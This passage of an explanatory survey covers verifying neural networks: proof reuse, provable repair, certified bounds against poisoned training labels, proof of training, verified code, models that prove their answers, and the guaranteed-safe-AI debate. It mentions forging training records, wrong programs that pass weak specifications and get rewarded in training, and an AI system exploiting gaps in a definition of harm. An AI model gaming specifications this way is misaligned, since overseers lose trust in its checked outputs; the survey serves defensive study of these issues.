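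*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies when templates save time on a single network. The fraction of time saved is roughly the share of properties that match a template times the share of layers the verifier can skip. If a seven-layer network has a template after the second layer and 80% of properties match, the saving is 0.8 × 5/7, or about 57%. If only 10% match, the saving is about 7%, and building and checking the templates can easily take longer than the time saved.

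Whether properties match depends on which ReLUs they leave undecided. A template that covers several properties must leave undecided every ReLU that any of them does, so if those ReLUs differ a lot between properties, the template becomes too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, first tries a small sample of properties and drops the templates if they seem unlikely to help. On average, it was only 1.13 times as fast as the previous way of using templates.

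*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speedups of up to 1.9 times from another kind of reuse. The verifier records combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that it has found impossible, and skips them when it checks a narrower version of the same question. This works only while the weights stay the same, because changing them can make an impossible combination possible.

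### Changing a network without breaking it

The methods above check a change after someone has made it. Provable repair starts with a list of requirements and looks for a change that meets them all.

In 2021, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur introduced a method of this kind that changes only one layer. The repaired network uses an unchanged copy of the original to determine which ReLUs are active, so changing the layer's weights doesn't affect that pattern. With the pattern fixed, the network's output depends linearly on those weights, and a linear solver can find the smallest change that works.

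For the one-weight network, the new example requires w = 1.5, but the old property requires w to be at most 1.25. No value of w meets both, and a solver would report the conflict instead of breaking the old property.

We could also add something to the network:

y = x + 2 × ReLU(x − 3)

Input 4 now gives 4 + 2 = 6, and nothing changes for inputs below 3. This is much closer to adding a rule in Soar, since we can read the patch's condition and remove the patch without touching the rest. In 2022, Feisi Fu and Wenchao Li published a method that adds patches designed to act only in the region around a faulty input.

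But a repair guarantees only the listed requirements. The patched network gives 9 for input 5. If the correct rule for large inputs is 1.5 × x, the answer should be 7.5. A patch that acted only very close to 4 would leave the original answer of 5, which is further off.

In continual learning, a network learns one task after another, and its old behaviour must be protected without knowing what the next task will be. In 2022 Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues proposed giving each weight an interval after each task. Later training can move the weight only within its interval, and interval arithmetic gives a bound on how much performance on the earlier task's examples can fall. In our example, we could keep w between 0 and 1.25. Training on the new example would stop at w = 1.25, so input 4 would give 5 instead of 6. The old property survives, but the network can't fully learn the new example. Each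 further task narrows the intervals, which leaves less room to learn the next one.

### Following every possible training run

Bound propagation passes a range of inputs through a network with fixed weights. It can also pass a range of weights through training. If some of the training data might be wrong or tampered with, the resulting range includes the weights of every network that training could have produced.

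*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) proved that intervals computed in this way are valid for ordinary gradient descent on batches of examples. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cover removed and replaced examples and to use more precise kinds of bound.

At each update, the method calculates the lowest and highest possible average gradient for each weight. The new interval is:

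new lower limit = old lower limit − step size × highest gradient
new upper limit = old upper limit − step size × lowest gradient

For the earlier network y = w × x, training starts at w = 1 with a step size of 0.1. The batch has two examples: input 1 should give 2, and input 2 should give 4. Someone may have changed one of these labels by up to 0.5.

With the correct labels, the gradients are (1 − 2) × 1 = −1 and (2 − 4) × 2 = −4, which add up to −5. Changing the first label moves this sum by at most 0.5, and changing the second moves it by at most 1. Only one label can be wrong, so the sum lies between −6 and −4 and the average between −3 and −2. After the update, w is between 1.2 and 1.3.

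For the second update on the same batch, the gradients depend on where w is in that interval. The first is between −0.8 and −0.7, and the second between −3.2 and −2.8. Allowing another 1 in either direction for the wrong label, the average is between −2.5 and −1.25, so:

new lower limit = 1.2 + 0.1 × 1.25 = 1.325
new upper limit = 1.3 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.55

The true limits are 1.35 and 1.525. The calculated interval is wider because it combines the lowest weight with the highest gradient, which actually occurs at the highest weight. This kind of error builds up over thousands of updates.

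After the last update, a verifier can check a property for every network in the final set. For example, it can prove that a prediction would have been the same whichever label was wrong. The guarantee assumes that the initial weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the step size are fixed. If someone can replace an example with anything, training must cap the size of each gradient, or a single example could move the weights by any amount.

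### How tight are the bounds?

Sosnin and colleagues compared several ways to calculate bounds on a classifier with ten weights, trained on 128 points, one of which could have the wrong label. Interval arithmetic took 2.2 seconds, and the widths of the final intervals totaled 340. Treating the whole training run as one integer programming problem took 54 minutes and reduced the total to 15.

They used interval arithmetic for everything larger, because training with it usually took less than twice as long. For a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, trained to predict household electricity use, they obtained useful bounds on the error even when every training example could be slightly wrong. The bounds got worse with wider or deeper networks and larger steps, and better with larger batches.

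On handwritten digits, one method first reduced each image to 32 numbers, then calculated how accurate the network was guaranteed to remain if some labels were wrong. This took seconds. A second method takes about 20 hours because it trains 3,000 networks on separate parts of the data and chooses the label with the most votes. If that label leads by 1,001 votes, 500 wrong labels can't change the result, because each affects only one network and so reduces the lead by at most two. The voting method gave stronger guarantees in every test.

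For larger networks, Sosnin and colleagues trained only the later layers. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the final layer of a small image network to recognise a new type of abnormal retinal scan, using batches of 6,000 images, half of which were the new type. They could prove that fine-tuning improved on the original network's accuracy as long as fewer than about 600 of the 3,000 new scans in each batch were mislabelled. They also fine-tuned the last part of a network that steers a car, and the bounds on its steering error grew quickly as they allowed for larger errors in the labels.

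These guarantees address a weakness of the earlier threshold learner, which a single wrong label could mislead without any sign of trouble. With a bound on the effect of wrong labels, we could tell which of its answers were at risk. But if the correct examples lead to the wrong rule, every network in the set may give the same wrong answer.

### Proving that training took place

Some researchers use "proof of training" to mean evidence that a developer carried out a particular training run. In proof of learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training, along with a record of the data used. Someone else can then repeat parts of the run and check that each leads from one saved set of weights to the next. The check has to allow small discrepancies because different hardware rounds numbers differently, and researchers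 later found ways to exploit this allowance to forge a record.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training use cryptography to show that certain weights came from running a stated procedure on a particular dataset, without revealing the weights or the data. They are much harder to forge, but producing them takes a lot of computation.

Both kinds of proof help settle who trained a network or whether a developer used the data they claim, but neither shows that the trained network is correct. For instance, a developer could prove that they had trained the one-weight network on the example that broke its property.

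### Training against a specification

Another approach is to include the specification in the loss, so that training penalises violations. *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (Chevallier and Whyte, 2022) does this for networks that plan movements. The specifications describe what must happen over a sequence of steps, such as "always stay at least 1 metre from the obstacle" or "eventually reach the door".

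The loss for a requirement that a ≤ b is a smoothed version of max(a − b, 0), which is zero if the requirement holds and grows with the violation. For a requirement that must "always" hold, the loss is a smoothed maximum of the losses at each step. If a path must always stay at least 1 metre from the obstacle and its distances at four steps are 3, 1.5, 0.8 and 2 metres, only the third step breaks the rule, and the loss without smoothing would be 0.2. Smoothing makes the loss suitable for gradient descent, and a parameter γ controls the amount of smoothing.

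Chevallier and Whyte used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the loss tends to zero as γ tends to zero if and only if the path satisfies the specification. They also proved that their formula for the gradient of the loss is correct, then used Isabelle to generate the code for the loss and its gradient.

They found that the code for an earlier system by Innes and Ramamoorthy defined one comparison differently from the paper and left out part of the loss for "until". A network trained with such code could minimise its loss perfectly and still violate the stated specification.

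The theorem is only about the loss, though. It doesn't show that gradient descent will reach a low loss, or that the network will behave well on paths it wasn't trained on. It also describes the limit as γ approaches zero, while training uses a positive γ. With γ = 0.1, even a four-step path that stays far from the obstacle has a loss of about 0.16, so we can't tell from the loss alone whether a path is safe.

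Researchers sometimes train image classifiers against the bounds that a verifier would calculate, as Das and colleagues describe. This pushes the network towards weights for which the bounds are tight enough to prove that small changes to an image don't affect its label. The proof holds for the region around each image whose final bounds are tight enough. It comes from the bounds on the finished network, so we'd have to calculate them again after any further training.

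### Is there anything like a recorded justification?

For a neural network, the closest thing to Soar's behaviour trace is training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular answer.

The influence function, a common tool, estimates how the trained model would change if we left out one example and trained again. It divides the example's gradient by the curvature of the total loss, which is how quickly that loss's gradient changes as the weights move.

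Suppose we train y = w × x on four examples, all with input 1. Three have the label 2, and the fourth has the label 6. The best weight is their average, 3. At this weight, the fourth example's gradient is 3 − 6 = −3, and the total curvature is 4, one for each example. The estimated change from removing the fourth example is −3/4, which would make the weight 2.25. The correct weight is 2. The estimate is off because it ignores the drop in curvature to 3 when we remove the example. If 999 examples had the label 2 and one had the label 6, the error would be negligible.

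Neural networks are harder because their loss can have many separate low points. Removing an example may send training towards a different one, which the curvature at the current weights can't reveal. Sosnin and colleagues note that certificates based on influence functions can be inaccurate for this reason, citing 2020 work by Samyadeep Basu and colleagues. In 2025 Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced MAGIC, an attribution method that calculates how examples affect the outcome by differentiating through the training run. They reported that its predictions were close to the results of retraining, whereas earlier methods' predictions often correlated only weakly with them.

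But even perfect attribution would not be a justification. In the example, we would learn that the fourth label raised the weight from 2 to 3, but not whether that label was a mistake, what the weight should be, or which inputs the rule covers. If a network correctly answers 5 + 7, the most influential examples might be other sums containing a 5 or a 7, whether the network had learned to add or was combining memorised answers. A list of influential examples has no steps to check, unlike a trace in Soar, where we can check each step and see which conditions the result depends on.

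Abstract gradient training can replace some of these estimates with proofs. It computes a set containing all the final weights that training could produce with up to n examples left out. If a prediction is the same for all the weights in that set, then leaving out any n examples wouldn't change it. This is stronger evidence about what caused the answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. If all the training sums used numbers below 57, a network's answer to 60 + 70 could pass this check whether it was 130 or 5.

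## Can checking each output replace verifying the network?

We could leave the network unverified and have it produce evidence along with each answer. A small, trusted program, the checker, then accepts or rejects the answer. Checks on past answers remain valid after further training, even though a proof about the network's weights might not. The developer can also retrain the network every week without changing the checker.

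Checking each output works because checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a few hundred lines of code can check formal proofs of any length. People can read and test a program of that size.

If the network outputs a program, we get an explicit rule with a justification, as we do from symbolic learners. The justification can be stronger than Soar's, because a proof about the program shows that it meets a specification someone else wrote, while a Soar trace shows only that a rule reproduces the agent's own reasoning.

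### A sorting program with a proof

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write verified code, divides a verified program into an implementation, a specification and a proof. Its programs are written in Dafny, Verus or Lean. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does most of the proof, using hints from the programmer that have no effect when the program runs. In Lean, the programmer builds the proof step by step.

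Suppose a language model writes this sorting program:

- **sort(L):** If L is empty, return it. Otherwise, sort everything after the first number, then insert the first number into the result.
- **insert(x, L):** If L is empty or x is no larger than its first number, put x at the front. Otherwise, leave the first number in place and insert x into the rest.

The specification is the earlier one for sorting, which requires the output to be in order and to be a permutation of the input (the same numbers, possibly rearranged).

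The main step of the proof shows that inserting x into an ordered list gives an ordered list with the same numbers plus x. If x goes at the front, it is no larger than the first number, so no larger than any of the others. Otherwise, the first number, y, is smaller than x. The rest of the list is shorter, so by induction, inserting x there gives an ordered list containing the rest and x. None of these numbers is smaller than y, so the list is still ordered with y at the front. Sorting starts from an empty list and inserts the numbers one at a time, so the program is correct for lists of every length.

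Now suppose we forget the second condition. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is in order. Weaker replacements for the condition don't solve the problem:

| What we require besides order | A wrong program that passes | Its output for 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Return an empty list | Empty |
| The same length as the input | Return that many zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
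| The same length and the same distinct values | List each value once in order, then repeat the largest | 1, 2, 2 |

The correct output is 1, 1, 2. Each of these wrong programs has a valid proof, so a perfect checker would accept it. This matters more when a network writes the code, because training that rewards any accepted program also rewards these wrong ones, and the first two are much easier to find than a real sorting method.

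Neither condition in the full specification limits how long this program can take. In the worst case, it makes about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million numbers.

### How often AI systems succeed

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These rates probably understate what current models can do. They also aren't directly comparable across languages, because the sets of problems were different. *AlgoVeri* allows a fairer comparison by setting the same classical algorithms in all three languages.

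The checker rejects 18% of the programs, and the 82% it accepts meet their specifications on every permitted input. On an ordinary coding benchmark, an 82% success rate would mean only that 82% of the programs gave the right outputs on a limited set of tests.

The same approach avoids a problem with extracting rules from networks. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes an automated method that turned a network trained to add into Python code. His group then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. A proof about an extracted program applies to the network only if the two always agree, but they don't need to agree if we run the program instead of the network.

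### Models that prove each answer

Often we want an answer to one question, not a program for answering all of them. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to give an answer and then convince a checker that it is right, sometimes over several rounds of questions. Two different guarantees apply:

- **Soundness:** for every input and every wrong answer, the checker accepts with probability at most s.
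- **Verifiability:** for an input drawn at random from a given distribution, the model gives an answer and convinces the checker with probability at least β.

Soundness is a property of the checker, and people prove it by analysing the checker's code. It holds even against a program that is designed to fool the checker and has unlimited computing power and a copy of that code. Verifiability is a property of the trained model and holds only on average. Together, they imply that the model is correct with probability at least β − s.

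We include the probability s because some checkers use random numbers. For example, to check a claimed product of two large matrices, we can multiply both sides by a random list of 0s and 1s and compare the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so it passes 20 independent checks less than once in a million. Those 20 checks take much less work than multiplying the matrices again.

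Amit and colleagues tested their approach on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose the model claims that the answer for 212 and 159 is 53. As proof, it gives the numbers 1 and −1, because:

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

The checker confirms that this sum is correct and that 53 divides both numbers. The sum shows that any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides 53, so none can be larger. The checker needs both tests. If the model output 1, the division test would pass, but no whole-number multiples of 212 and 159 add up to 1. If it output 212, the sum would be easy to produce, but 212 doesn't divide 159. In this case s is zero, so the checker never accepts a wrong answer.

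The researchers trained small transformers, with 6.3 million weights, on numbers up to 10,000. They tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

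The reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded accepted proofs, took over a month. Training with the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for this task, took about 75 minutes and worked better.

On 1,000 pairs, the best model would give about 14 wrong answers, all of which the checker would reject. The checker would also reject about 26 correct answers because their proofs were faulty. The remaining answers, roughly 960, would be certain to be right. The model trained only on answers was correct slightly more often, but a user couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong.

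Amit and colleagues also prove that training on accepted proofs produces a model with a failure rate of at most ε, on average, if the number of examples is proportional to C²/ε², where C is the largest number of tokens in a proof. Halving the failure rate or doubling the maximum proof length therefore takes four times as many examples. But the theorem assumes that the training objective has a simple shape, with no local peaks lower than the highest one, which isn't generally true for deep networks.

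### Mathematics with and without Lean

Mathematicians can use Lean to check AI-written proofs in the same way. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. We can't calculate a success rate from these numbers, since a family can contain several proofs of one result and OpenAI chose which results to publish.

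OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The release includes Lean versions of many but not all of the proofs, and OpenAI plans to add more.

If Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians don't have to check the argument, but they still have to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the manuscript's claims. A missing condition could make a famous conjecture much easier to prove, as it did for sorting. For manuscripts without a Lean proof, they have to check the argument too. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that this can take months or years for a major result. OpenAI acknowledges that proofs without a formal check may contain errors. When it released the manuscripts, mathematicians had not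 confirmed the most prominent claims, which include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open problem in computer science.

### What a checker can't provide

Checking an answer doesn't reveal what rule the network used to find it. Amit and colleagues found that their models could prove answers for more pairs of integers than they could have using only the steps of Euclid's algorithm included in their training examples. The models had therefore learned something more general, but the checker couldn't show what they had learned or which pairs they would fail on.

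A checker also can't guarantee that the network will produce an acceptable answer. We can ask again after a rejection, but this may not help if the failures come from a few kinds of difficult input. In a collision-avoidance system, having no answer could be as dangerous as having a wrong one, so the system needs a fallback. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving self-driving cars a backup system that only has to meet a smaller set of core safety requirements.

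Some tasks have no useful checker. Recognising cats has no complete specification to check against. Addition does, and the three-state automaton from earlier would catch every wrong sum. But it has to read every column, which is about as much work as adding the numbers, so we might as well use a calculator instead of the network. Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, but producing the proof may take far too long.

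### Can we prove that an AI system is safe?

It is harder to specify what an answer will do once someone acts on it. We can check that a program sorts a list, but checking that a robot's plan won't injure anyone requires a description of the robot's surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which combines three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
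- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't

The verifier can check either the AI system or only its outputs, and in the second case the network can remain a black box. One example is translating a program from C to Rust, where the specification requires the two versions to behave the same way and rules out certain security flaws. For physical systems, the guarantee holds only to the extent that the world model is accurate.

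Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe under the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose ε is 0.01% and the system takes one step per second. The guaranteed probability of safety is about 70% for an hour, but only about 0.02% for a day. These are lower bounds, so the system might be much safer than the proof guarantees.

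Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that we won't get strong guarantees about the physical world in the near future. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this didn't prove that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites estimates that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

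Biology is even harder to model. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, we'd need detailed measurements of a particular body to set the simulation's starting state. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that proving DNA sequences harmless is far beyond current science. It supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety research.

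Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything. For example, it can allow for a range of human behaviour, and the system can be required to be safe whatever people do within that range. They also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be inaccurate.

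They also reply that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately. This reply is less convincing, because a dangerous system only needs one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. The system's knowledge might also be in a form that no one can check.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is very difficult to define precisely, and that a system might exploit any gap between the definition and what people meant. They suggest using AI to find cases where two proposed specifications give different results. For sorting, the list 2, 1, 1 is such a case, since the output 1, 2, 2 meets the weaker specification but fails the full one. We can tell that this output is wrong because we already know what sorting means, whereas people may disagree about whether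 a particular action is harmful.

The two sides disagree about DNA partly because they are discussing different specifications. A reader replying to Dickson points out that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose something much narrower, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the machine can compare each order with the list, and no one has to simulate a human body. Someone could plausibly prove that the machine's software makes this comparison correctly. The proof wouldn't cover a pathogen that isn't on the list, and Dickson's objection still applies there.
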